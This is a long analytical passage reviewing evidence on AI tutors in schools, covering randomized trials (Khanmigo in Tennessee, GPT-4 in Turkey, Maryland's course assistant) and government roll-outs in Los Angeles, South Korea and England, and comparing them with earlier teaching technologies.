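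Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year. In the second year, when they practised more, they gained 0.08 SD more. These gains were measured on the district's regular test, which Khan Academy did not write. But the platform uses pupils' scores on that test to choose their exercises, so the exercises may have matched the test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from the state test, which the platform does not use in this way.

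The gains were about what earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor would predict from the same amount of practice, perhaps because pupils made little use of Khanmigo. In the second year, 96 per cent of the 563 pupils whose messages could be matched to their exercises tried it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

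Most of the messages were also very thin:

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short answer, without explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Jokes, essay requests and other unrelated matter | 9.3% |

Khanmigo kept asking questions that invited short answers, so pupils who gave them were not necessarily being lazy. But pupils who were stuck rarely asked for an explanation, the main thing an AI tutor can offer that older practice software could not. Chalkbeat reports that Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, had already called the tutor a "non-event" for most students.

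Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers to stress a gain of 0.14 SD. That is an estimate for pupils who stayed in the remedial sessions all year. In the second year, pupils in the chosen grades spent on average 61 per cent of their time in the programme, because many improved enough to leave, and

0.084 / 0.61 = 0.14.

The division assumes that pupils who left gained nothing lasting from the sessions they attended, so 0.14 may be too high. *Teaching with Gemini* uses a similar adjustment to estimate an effect of 0.38 SD for pupils who completed 12 hours. That adjustment assumes that pupils who completed 11 hours gained nothing, which is unlikely.

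Pupils may use a tutor more if teachers set the work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, a mathematics site with an AI tutor that was available to about 6,000 pupils in Arizona in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could talk to the tutor aloud. Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who did less. But use of Goblins was not assigned at random, so the pupils who did more may have scored higher because they were keener. Two problems a week is also very little work, and only 6 per cent of pupils used the site for half an hour a week.

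### Good practice scores and poor exam results

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) showed that pupils can do better with an AI tool while learning less. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in class under one of three randomly assigned conditions. Some had an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, some had a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their notes and textbooks. They then took an exam without AI.

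Pupils scored 48 per cent higher in practice with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with the hint-giving version. But those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower on the exam than pupils who had never had AI, according to Machine Herald's *AI Tutoring Reaches the Classroom at Scale* (2026). The hint-giving version avoided this harm, as Oreopoulos and Low note, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam. A school that judged either tool by homework marks would have greatly overestimated its effect on exam scores.

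The likely reason is that pupils let the chatbot solve the problems for them. A pupil who asks how to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and copies out x = 5 has the right answer, but hasn't practised subtracting 5 and dividing by 3, the steps needed in the exam.

But limits on a tutor do not always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied a textbook passage for an economics exam, with rewards for good results. Some also had an AI tutor based on GPT-4. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports that access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students who could use it freely scored 0.21 SD higher than those who first had to read on their own.

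The restricted tutor in the Turkish experiment withheld answers, while the one in the economics experiment only made students wait. The economics students were also adults studying a text in a laboratory, with no exercises to copy answers into. The Turkish result is therefore more relevant to a school choosing a tutor for mathematics homework.

### Opposite results in university courses

The University of Maryland had developed an AI assistant for its courses and was considering giving it to all 40,000 of its students. According to Barshay, the provost asked Jing Liu, a researcher there, to study it first. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report on the trial in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The trial took place in autumn 2025 with 2,379 students and 30 instructors, 15 of whom were chosen by lottery to add the assistant to their courses.

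Grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant in comparisons between sections of the same course. They were 0.29 SD lower across all the courses, but that estimate is less certain. Students with the assistant also participated less in the course's online activities, by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was greater among students who were the first in their family to go to college.

The trial had only thirty instructors, and course grades are not an independent test, because instructors mark differently. The fall in participation is harder to dismiss, since it was large in both comparisons. The university also had good reason to hope for a better result from its own product, and its provost co-wrote the paper. The trial is good evidence against assuming that giving students an assistant will do no harm.

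*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found the reverse, with a gain of 0.32 SD and a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers compared each class's results with those of earlier years, with and without the tools. The measure was better than Maryland's because it came mostly from supervised pen-and-paper exams. Instructors who build a tool may fit it more closely to the course's work, so that students use it for the exercises and do not skip them, but neither trial tested this directly.

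### AI tutors compared with human tutors

*AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths*, published by the education magazine Tes on 1 December 2026, reports on a study by the University of Cambridge's publishing and assessment arm, one of the few experiments to put an AI tutor and a mathematics teacher in the same role. 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese report from the news agency Xinhua, describes the design. Students aged 16 to 18 at one English college worked on hard problems in two 20-minute sessions. Each student was randomly assigned Khan Academy's AI tutor, a one-to-one teacher, or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. The AI tutor and the teachers gave hints but no answers.

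The researchers analysed the answers of 149 students. The AI tutor seemed to help students keep trying, but the teachers were better at helping them master difficult problems and at reducing stress. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, in its notice *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, calls teaching with AI fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. The sessions were very short, and each group had only about 50 students. One-to-one human tuition is the most expensive arrangement a school could choose, and a school short of mathematics teachers could not offer it to every student.

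A trial with 165 pupils in five English secondary schools was more favourable to AI. Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested an AI model that drafted replies for tutors on Eedi, a mathematics website. According to Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, pupils solved 66 per cent of problems on the next topic after AI-assisted chats, 61 per cent after chats with human tutors alone and 56 per cent after ready-made hints. An expert tutor checked each message before the pupil saw it, so these pupils still had a qualified mathematics tutor, although perhaps one who could work faster. Eedi's *Launched* describes a second trial in which a human still reviews every AI message.

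*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test. Both the AI and human tutors saw each student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the final one.

In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had students take one lesson in a well-designed class and another with an AI tutor, in random order. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test straight afterwards. Students used a tutor prepared for these lessons, not a general chatbot. According to KQED, Kestin gave it the same exercises and feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and it told students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The trial covered two lessons, and Harvard students need much less help than most to keep working alone.

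### Why the results differ

The longer trials differed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause of any difference in results:

| Place | Who led or supervised | Extra lesson time? | Length | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Mathematics teacher | Not by design | 8 weeks | +0.26 SD |
| Nigeria | Teachers after school | Yes | 6 weeks | +0.23 SD (English) |
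| Tennessee | Remedial teacher or specialist | No | 2 school years | +0.06 SD a year |
| Maryland | Course instructor | No | 1 semester | −0.37 SD (same course) |

Supervision explains some of the pattern, but only if it means more than having an adult in the room. In Tennessee there was an adult for every few pupils, yet most pupils did not ask the AI tutor for help. The Turkish pupils also practised at school, and the ordinary chatbot still harmed their results. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the task, checked that pairs were working and discussed the answers, so pupils used Gemini as part of the lesson rather than only if they got stuck and chose to.

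Experiments that varied the amount of human support have had mixed results. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found that human support made American elementary pupils use an AI reading tutor more. Oreopoulos and Low report that it did not raise their achievement. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal) found large benefits from closer supervision in 83 Indian boarding schools that all had Khan Academy, but the pupils used ordinary practice software, not an AI tutor.

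The amount of use matters, but it accounts for only part of the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Classes in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini and gained 0.016 SD an hour. Tennessee's pupils averaged 10.8 hours on Khan Academy in the second year and gained about 0.008 SD an hour. If they had practised for 15 hours at the same rate, they would have gained

15 × 0.008 = 0.12 SD,

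still less than half the gain in Sierra Leone. The hours are not quite alike, since Tennessee's were mostly spent on exercises and Sierra Leone's on conversations with the chatbot. If conversation is what helps, Tennessee's pupils got a much smaller dose than their hours suggest.

Extra lesson time could account for much of the gain in Nigeria and Ghana, but probably not in Sierra Leone, where Gemini replaced half the ordinary lessons. Even there, a few classes may have had additional mathematics lessons, since four 45-minute periods a week come to 24 hours over eight weeks and some classes logged more than that with Gemini. At Maryland, the fall in participation suggests that the assistant took time away from other work.

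The Turkish trial gives the best evidence that a tutor's design matters, because it randomly assigned similar pupils to two versions of the same model. A tutor that withholds answers can prevent pupils from copying, but withholding answers did not make pupils talk to Khanmigo. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a tutor on more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district during a single class period. Pupils with AI help worked more slowly but correctly answered a larger share of the questions they reached, especially after a mistake. A week later, on a test without help, their advantage was small and uncertain.

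The order of the exercises may also matter. The Hechinger Report describes a trial in which Taiwanese programming students all had the same AI tutor. The only difference was whether the problems came in a fixed order or one matched to the student. The students had volunteered for an optional course, and many already knew some programming, so the trial is a poor guide to pupils who are behind.

The evidence is mixed on whether novelty explains the large gains in short trials. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that pupils rushed to class, as pupils at Roanoke had rushed to their machines in 1960. But the number of messages to Gemini stayed high until the last week, when some schools had probably finished, and Tennessee's gains were larger in the second year than in the first. In that second year, Tennessee pupils who were new to the programme because they had just moved up into one of the chosen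 grades gained 0.22 SD, while those in their second year of it gained 0.09 SD. This difference fits a novelty effect, but the groups were small, and pupils who did well had left the remedial classes, so the ones who stayed may have been harder to teach. A longer trial in Sierra Leone would be the best way to find out.

The comparison groups may matter as much as any of these differences. The Tennessee trial compared its tutor with small-group teaching and, in most schools, other practice software. The Sierra Leone trial compared Gemini with ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. The same tutor could easily have a larger effect in the second setting even if it were used no better, as with the satellite lessons in rural Ghana.

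### How quickly the results go out of date

The models change faster than researchers can finish a trial. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro after six of the nine weeks in which classes took part. The researchers allowed this because schools would also use whatever version was current. The 0.26 SD effect is therefore an average over two models, and nobody can say which helped more. The Turkish, Nigerian and economics trials all used GPT-4, which dates from 2023 and makes more mistakes than current models.

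Better models should make some findings obsolete. A tutor that explains fractions wrongly may confuse a pupil, but newer models make such errors less often, so the Cambridge finding about the quality of help may also change. *StudentBench* accounts for this by adding new AI tutors as they appear and randomly assigning students to them, which lets it compare successive models on the same kind of test.

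Findings about pupils' behaviour are likely to last longer. A more accurate chatbot is a better source of answers to copy, so the harm in the Turkish trial could get worse with a newer model if the design stayed the same. A more capable tutor also doesn't help a pupil who never writes to it. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically on the exercise page, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils sent it messages. Khan Academy has since redesigned it again so that it joins in throughout the practice, and that version needs its own trial. Adding voice or letting the tutor see pupils' written work might also draw more pupils in, but this has not yet been shown.

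### No trial in a class without a qualified teacher

None of these trials placed an AI tutor in classes that had no qualified teacher and compared them with similar classes that had only a substitute or nobody. The experiments in which AI took over a human's teaching were mostly very short and involved older students (sixth-formers, undergraduates or people preparing for graduate school). In the trials that lasted weeks or years, AI supplemented a teacher's work or was used in lessons a teacher ran. The Sierra Leone trial comes closest, since some of its teachers may have been poorly qualified. But every class kept its teacher, and the researchers say the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

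A Stanford University review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, shows how little research there was to draw on. It covers tutoring and other uses of AI in schools, such as writing and exam practice. Only 20 of about 800 studies could show cause and effect, according to *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a newsletter critical of AI in schools. The review was out by April 2026, before the results from Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Maryland. Those trials add a good deal of evidence but leave the same gap.

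The missing trial would not be especially hard to run. A district with forty mathematics posts it cannot fill could randomly assign twenty of the classes an AI tutor and a supervising adult, while the other twenty kept whatever substitutes the schools could find. Both groups would take an independent test without AI at the end of the year. This would be fair to the pupils, since the district could not give either group a qualified teacher. England's government already plans to provide AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils, although researchers cited by Tes consider the evidence for such tutors "lacking".

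## AI tutoring roll-outs in Los Angeles, South Korea and England

Los Angeles, South Korea and England all launched AI programmes for pupils before trials had produced much evidence. Los Angeles wanted pupils to miss less school, while South Korea and England wanted to give poorer children some of the individual help that richer families buy from private tutors. None of them acted mainly because it lacked teachers, so the programmes are weak evidence on whether AI can stand in for a missing teacher. They are more useful as examples of how public authorities buy such tools and check on them afterwards.

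### The Los Angeles chatbot

In 2024 the Los Angeles school district introduced Ed, a chatbot in the form of an animated talking sun, supplied by a startup called AllHere Education. Gizmodo's *Another Forbes 30 Under 30 CEO Is Indicted for Fraud* reports that Ed was supposed to reduce absenteeism and increase pupils' engagement, and that the district agreed to spend up to $6 million on it. Ed did not take over any teacher's lessons and was not meant to address teacher vacancies.

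AllHere collapsed and filed for bankruptcy the same year. The district switched off Ed, although in November it still hoped to salvage the chatbot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024). The district also faced a privacy complaint from a former AllHere engineer, who alleged that the chatbot had unnecessarily shared pupils' personal information with other companies, against the district's rules. Such a complaint is harder to resolve once the supplier has no staff or money.

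That November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. Prosecutors allege that she took nearly $10 million from investors by lying about the company's revenue, and spent some of it on a house and her wedding. She pleaded not guilty in December and went free on a $350,000 bond, Inner City Press (2024) reported from the court. By April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*. The charges concern what she told investors, so they have no bearing on whether Ed helped pupils.

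The fraud allegations against AllHere's founder bear on how a district can check a supplier. *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege* (Fittes, 2024) describes an alleged deception that included emails forged to look as if they came from a financial consultant. If the prosecutors are right, AllHere's accounts fooled investors who had their own money at stake, and they would probably have fooled a school district too. But with a few phone calls, a district could have asked the company's other customers what they were paying.

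Because Ed was a supplement, pupils still had their teachers when it disappeared, though the district lost money and time. If a school had relied on AllHere's software for its only algebra lessons, the company's collapse would have left a class with no algebra, much as the closure of Ohio's largest online school left 12,000 pupils looking for another school mid-year.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

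South Korea's programme was far larger. In 2023 the government of President Yoon Suk-yeol announced that AI would become the core of classroom learning, according to Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* (2025). Its main tool was the AI digital textbook, software meant to give weaker pupils extra support and stronger ones more advanced material. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, says the government hoped to make families less dependent on *hagwons*, the expensive private institutes where many Korean children study after school. The textbooks were to be compulsory from 2025 in mathematics, English and computer science.

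South Korea's AI textbook plan was not a response to a teacher shortage. Every class would keep its teacher, and schools would get extra staff, called "digital tutors", to help in lessons with the AI textbooks, as the World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* describes. Every pupil would also have a device, and school networks needed upgrading. The ministry set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025), which adds that teachers would have to become facilitators more than instructors.

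Twelve publishers and other applicants won approval for 76 AI textbooks, The Asia Business Daily reported. By then, after hearing from schools, the ministry had dropped Korean and home economics from the plan and put off social studies and science until 2027. Many teachers and parents still thought the ministry was pushing the policy through without enough groundwork. In January 2025, two months before the launch, it made the textbooks voluntary for a one-year trial instead of compulsory. The publishers protested at a press conference because they had developed the books expecting that every school would have to buy them.

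The textbooks reached classrooms in March. Technical failures followed, and pupils and teachers complained of factual errors and extra work. Scroll.in puts the adoption rate in the first semester at 37 per cent. A Korean report, summarised by AACRAO, an American association of college registrars, put it at around 30 per cent of schools in August.

The policy had meanwhile lost its sponsor, President Yoon. The National Assembly impeached him in December 2024 after he tried to impose martial law, and he left office in April. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, had campaigned on rescinding the AI textbook policy. On 4 August 2025, five months after the launch, the Assembly narrowed the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books, which excluded AI textbooks. Publishers warned of layoffs and of confusion in schools (Choi, 2025, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*).

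Schools could still use the software as optional material, but the vote removed the legal basis for paying for it. A computer science teacher told The Korea Herald that some schools had secured subscriptions for the second semester, but without textbook status it was "now almost impossible to use them in class". The adoption rate fell in the second semester, probably in part because of the loss of funding, so the fall is a poor measure of how much teachers disliked the textbooks.

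Neither the decision to make the textbooks compulsory nor the one to demote them seems to have been based on what pupils learned. One semester was too short to show what they had learned, particularly with software that kept failing. The critics were right that the ministry had hurried, and a voluntary year was a sensible concession. But if the ministry had chosen by lottery which willing schools went first, the Assembly could have had some evidence on learning when it voted.

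The publishers' losses may also affect later programmes. The government promised a compulsory market, dropped the requirement two months before the launch and cut the funding five months after the launch. Companies that saw this have good reason to ask for a guaranteed payment next time, which would move the risk back to the public.

### England's plan for disadvantaged pupils

England's government bases its case for AI tutoring on a gap in exam results. In 2024–25, only 25.6 per cent of disadvantaged pupils got at least a grade 5, a "strong pass", in English and mathematics, compared with 52.8 per cent of other pupils (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). The government's January 2026 announcement, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, argues that one-to-one tutoring can speed up a pupil's learning by around five months,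 that children from wealthier families are far more likely to get it, and that AI could offer something like it to everyone. The programme responds to a shortage of affordable tutors rather than of classroom teachers, and the government promises that the tools will complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it.

The five-month figure comes from research on human tutors. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), the charity whose research the government cited, found that tutoring worked best in sessions of about 30 minutes, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks. Ten weeks at that rate provides 15 to 25 hours with an adult who expects the pupil to turn up. Pupils in Tennessee averaged less than 11 hours on Khan Academy in a whole school year, although they had time set aside for it. Becky Francis, who runs the EEF, said the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy".

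The number of pupils also needs some care. The January announcement counted 450,000 children a year on free school meals in Years 9 to 11, when pupils are 13 to 16. By April, when the government published *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, it had narrowed the programme to Years 9 and 10, but it kept the same figure. If the three year groups are about the same size, two of them contain only

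450,000 × 2/3 = 300,000

such children, and not all of them will use a tutor regularly.

### The firms and what they are paid for

In June the government publicised six British-based firms as its partners: Eedi, ElevenLabs, Learn Anything, Medly AI, Zero Gravity and Pearson, which is working with the AI company Anthropic. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, on the importance of backing firms "based here at home". But two other firms, Google and Flint, had also won contracts. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) reports that Google dropped out within weeks and the consultancy PA Consulting took its place. The government would not discuss the negotiations, but said it could not offer one supplier better terms than the rest.

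Each firm gets £300,000 (£360,000 with tax) for research and development, which does not include any tutoring for schools. The official contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, states that the government will obtain the finished tools separately. The firms keep the rights to their own prototypes, but the government will own the quality standard they develop with schools and will share it with other companies. This approach is more cautious than those of Los Angeles and South Korea, because the government can lose a supplier, as it lost Google, without disrupting a service that pupils already use.

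The notice also describes the AI tutors already on sale as limited in number, scope and evidence. A government-funded pilot reached a similar conclusion about educational software in general. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reports that many firms made claims for their products and that most of these claims were "impossible to substantiate".

Soon after becoming prime minister in the summer of 2026, Andy Burnham dissolved the department that had awarded the contracts. It was unclear at the time whether the Department for Education would run the programme alone or share it with a new business department. Governments routinely make such changes, but an official who did not sign a contract may be slower to notice that a supplier has missed its targets.

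### Testing before 2027

Each firm is working with partner schools, which try out its product while the firm revises it. Teachers supervise these tests, which were due to start in the summer of 2026. The tools cover English, mathematics, science and modern languages. The government wants the successful tools available nationally by the end of 2027. At the end of the pilot, the firms will report on the impact of their own tools.

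More independent evidence should come from a separate scheme for testing educational technology, which the government's programme page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, names as one of the places where it will measure the tutors' effects. FE Week reports that this scheme has £23 million, runs for four years and will involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges from September 2026. According to the Education Endowment Foundation, it begins with up to 100 rapid evaluations. The EEF will then spend £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials, or other robust evaluations, of the most promising products. That comes to about

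£7,000,000 / 15 = £467,000

for each, which is more than any firm is getting to develop its tutor. Good evaluation is expensive, and England has budgeted for it in advance, as South Korea apparently did not.

AI tutors may reach every school before trials of them have finished. Suppose a tutor does well in a rapid evaluation during 2026–27 and enters a randomised trial in September 2027. If the trial lasts one school year, pupils will take the final test in summer 2028, half a year after the tool is due to be available to every school. By then, many of the comparison schools may be using it too. The government could avoid this by releasing each tool only to schools in a trial until the results are in, but ministers would have to give up their target date for making the tools available to all schools.

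### Who watches the conversations

The Tutors' Association, which represents about 1,500 individual tutors and 500 companies and other corporate members, fears that children will use the tools with no adult involved. Kenney, in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, quotes its vice-president, Carl Morris, who argued that teachers' help with the design does not guarantee that one will be there when a child is learning. Its president, John Nichols, was worried about what would happen if a child disclosed abuse or another danger to the chatbot. He also doubted that a single teacher could look at every conversation in detail. In a class of 30 where each pupil spends half an hour a week with the tutor, the conversations come to

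30 × 0.5 = 15 hours

a week. A teacher can read faster than pupils type, but not by enough to fit this into an ordinary week. The association has an obvious interest, because its members sell what the government hopes to offer free. Its point about workload holds all the same.

Susan Acland-Hood, the most senior official at the Department for Education, told a parliamentary committee that she did not expect pupils to sit in rows in front of screens, and that the tools were for "out-of-classroom things, such as homework support". Her statement addresses the fear that AI will replace lessons, but using the tools outside the classroom makes oversight harder. Teachers supervise the tests but usually not homework, so good results from the partner schools may not carry over to a child working alone. The programme page mentions use both inside and outside the classroom, and a trial would need to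 report results for the two separately.

In a National Education Union survey of members in English state schools, 14 per cent supported the AI tutoring policy, 49 per cent opposed it and 36 per cent had no opinion, according to Kenney, in *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*. Union members are not a random sample of teachers, and these members had not yet seen the tools. Some opponents called the policy a way to avoid giving schools more money. Their suspicion is reasonable, because one English supplier has already replaced human tutors with AI. Korbey (2026) reports in *AI wants to teach the class* that Third Space Learning, which had provided human mathematics tutors for about a decade, moved almost all of its tutoring to a chatbot called Skye in 2025. The company's chief executive, Tom Hooper, argued that schools had never been able to afford enough human sessions per pupil.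 If he is right, some pupils will get tutoring they would not have had, while others will lose a human tutor.

Ben Williamson, who studies education policy, makes a more basic criticism, summarised in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026). He sees three years of English policy as officials building a prototype, piloting it and then expecting to scale it up nationally. He objects that this leaves little room to treat AI in schools as a "contested technology" that the public might want to debate or refuse.

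Acland-Hood suggested that the outcome is open, telling the committee, "If it does not work, we will not do it." She may well mean it, and the research contracts allow the government to withdraw. But Williamson is right that the published plan gives a date for national availability and a number of children who will benefit, without stating what test result would stop the programme. Officials can cancel a project much more easily if they have written down the conditions for doing so before ministers start promising it to parents.

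### Schools that choose AI as the main instructor

Alpha School, a group of American private schools, has gone much further than any of these governments. Pupils learn academic subjects entirely from apps, which adjust to what each pupil knows, for about two hours each morning. They spend the rest of the day on projects and life skills. Adults called guides, many of them former teachers, find out what motivates each child and give emotional support, but do not need to know the subjects. The group has 22 locations and charges between $10,000 and $65,000 a year.

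Most of the apps are not conversational AI tutors. Joe Liemandt, Alpha's principal, made his fortune in software and has committed $1 billion to the project. He told Korbey that AI was most useful for producing personalised lesson plans, and harshly criticised chatbots that pupils use to cheat. In some ways the mornings are closer to programmed instruction, with small steps and constant checks, although software now chooses the steps. Carl Hendrick, an education researcher who helped to design Alpha's learning platform, argues that its pupils spend less time on screens, and more with people, than the average student. Benjamin Riley, who runs an organisation that studies AI and learning, thinks the model is "doomed to fail" because no software can tell what a young child struggling with a new idea is thinking.

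Liemandt says that most Alpha pupils progress at twice the average rate. The figure comes from the school. The average pupil is also a poor comparison, because families who pay such fees and choose such an unusual school are likely to have children who would have done well elsewhere.

Liemandt also attributes only 10 per cent of the school's success to technology and 90 per cent to motivation, which is the guides' job. The percentages can hardly be exact, but if he is even roughly right, a school that bought the apps and had a temporary substitute supervise the class would lack the more important part, the guides' work of motivating pupils.

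GEMS Education, a private school company based in Dubai, plans to open a similar programme, GR8 School, in 2027, so there are no results yet. GEMS Education (2026) describes it as a "school within a school" that combines self-paced learning through AI with teachers and industry experts. The software will track pupils' progress, and teachers, whom the company calls "human mentors", will step in when needed, according to Tes' *GEMS plans AI-led learning in schools from 2027* (2026). GR8 School's fees may differ from those of other GEMS schools, but the company's customers are often wealthy. Its most expensive school charges $31,500 to $56,000 a year, according to The National's *Inside Dubai's new $100m school leading UAE's super premium education vision* (2025).

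GEMS is not short of applicants either. It welcomed 1,550 new educators to its schools in August 2026 (GEMS Education, 2026). Its AI programme could still reduce the demand for teachers, but that would be the company's choice, not a response to difficulty hiring. *Will teachers be replaced by AI in classrooms?* (Abigael and Gillett, 2026) reports warnings from experts that some teaching jobs in the United Arab Emirates could become redundant.

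By contrast, parents at schools that cannot hire teachers have seldom chosen the arrangement and often cannot afford to leave it. The adult in the room may change from week to week, and nobody may be responsible for motivating the pupils. Some of these schools already use AI as the teacher. George Greenbury, a former teacher who helped to create an AI tutor called Inkling, told Korbey that his company had designed it as extra support, but that some schools were using it more widely "because otherwise their students would not have a teacher". He believes pupils learn more in an hour with Inkling than they did in an hour in his classroom. He has a stake in the product, and Korbey reports no exam results to support this.

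## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A lack of trained teachers was the main motive in about three of the eight cases. Most of the others had more to do with tight budgets, low test scores, a legal limit on class sizes or the cost of private tutoring.

| Case | Main motive | What it replaced | Adult in the room | Counterfactual | Learning result | Who lost out | Oversight fault |
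|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed instruction, 1954–70 | Too few mathematics teachers, crowded schools | Lessons in Roanoke, often only practice elsewhere | Teacher, sometimes forbidden to help | Ordinary lessons, or no algebra yet | +0.08 SD on average in secondary schools | Slow pupils, unfinished when the next course began | The publisher was deeply involved in the main trial |
| Teaching by contract, 1969–71 | Low scores among poorer pupils | Reading and mathematics lessons | The firms' teachers | Ordinary lessons | No clear gain | Taxpayers, who took back the firms' risk | Leaked test questions, badly matched control schools |
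| Television in American Samoa and El Salvador, from 1964 | Untrained teachers | The main lessons | Class teacher | The same teachers without television | Unclear in Samoa, little from television itself in El Salvador | Teachers, through lost control or double shifts | No baseline in Samoa, a promoter as evaluator |
| Broadcasts in Mexico, Nicaragua, Ghana and China | Few teachers for rural schools | Subject specialists in Mexico, some lessons elsewhere | Class teacher | Often no secondary school in Mexico, weak lessons elsewhere | +0.4 years of schooling in Mexico, +0.23 SD in mathematics in Ghana | Pupils in schools without a signal or books | Nicaragua's project wrote its own test |
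| MOOCs in San José and India | Budget cuts in California, wider access and missing staff in India | College courses | Often nobody, or a guide from outside the subject | A classroom course, a wait or no course | Lower pass rates in San José, unknown in India | Remedial students, pupils without computers | Data too late to act on, enrolments counted instead of learning |
| Online courses in American schools | Class-size law, missing courses, some vacancies | Classroom courses | Anyone from a certified teacher to nobody | A classroom teacher, or no course | From +0.4 to −0.3 SD in algebra | Pupils at full-time online schools | Ohio paid for pupils with no record of taking part |
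| AI tutor trials, 2024–26 | Cheaper individual help | Some lessons or practice | Usually a teacher | Ordinary lessons or other practice | From +0.36 to −0.37 SD | Students in Maryland, whose grades fell | No trial in classes without a qualified teacher |
| AI roll-outs in Los Angeles, South Korea and England | Absence, cost of private tutors | Little, as most tools were supplements | Teacher in class, perhaps nobody at home | Ordinary lessons | Not yet known | South Korean publishers, the Los Angeles district | Launch plans made before trial results |

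The learning results come from different tests and kinds of study, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. The results are still enough to test four general claims about what makes such schemes work or fail.

### What pupils would otherwise have had

One claim is that results depend mostly on what pupils would otherwise have had. This fits the online algebra course well, which raised scores in Maine and Vermont, where most of the comparison pupils had not yet studied algebra, and lowered them in North Carolina, where the comparison pupils had a teacher. A 2008 study in India by Linden also supports the claim. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, Linden found that computer lessons helped pupils who took them on top of their ordinary classes, but did great harm when pupils missed class for them. The charity that ran the schools had good results, so the missed classes were probably good.

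The AI tutor trials fit this claim worst. Without the AI tools, students at Maryland and at the 19 universities would all have had ordinary courses with their usual instructors, yet the tools lowered results in the first trial and raised them in the second. Different measures may explain some of that gap, but they don't explain the Turkish result. There, one version of GPT-4 harmed pupils' exam scores and the other did not, although pupils would have had the same teaching without either version.

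"Mostly" is therefore too strong, because the counterfactual limits how much pupils can gain or lose but doesn't determine whether they will get the possible gain. That limit is why a village without a secondary school is such a favourable place to start.

### The adult in the room

Another claim is that an adult who teaches around the lesson matters more than the medium. *Engaging Teachers with Technology Increased Achievement, Bypassing Teachers Did Not* (Beg, Halim and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Pakistan, four months of video-based lessons led by trained class teachers raised mathematics and science scores by 0.3 SD, while similar content on pupils' own tablets lowered them by 0.4 SD. The programmes differed in device as well as in the teacher's role, so the teacher may not account for the whole 0.7 SD difference, but the content can hardly explain it because it was similar in both.

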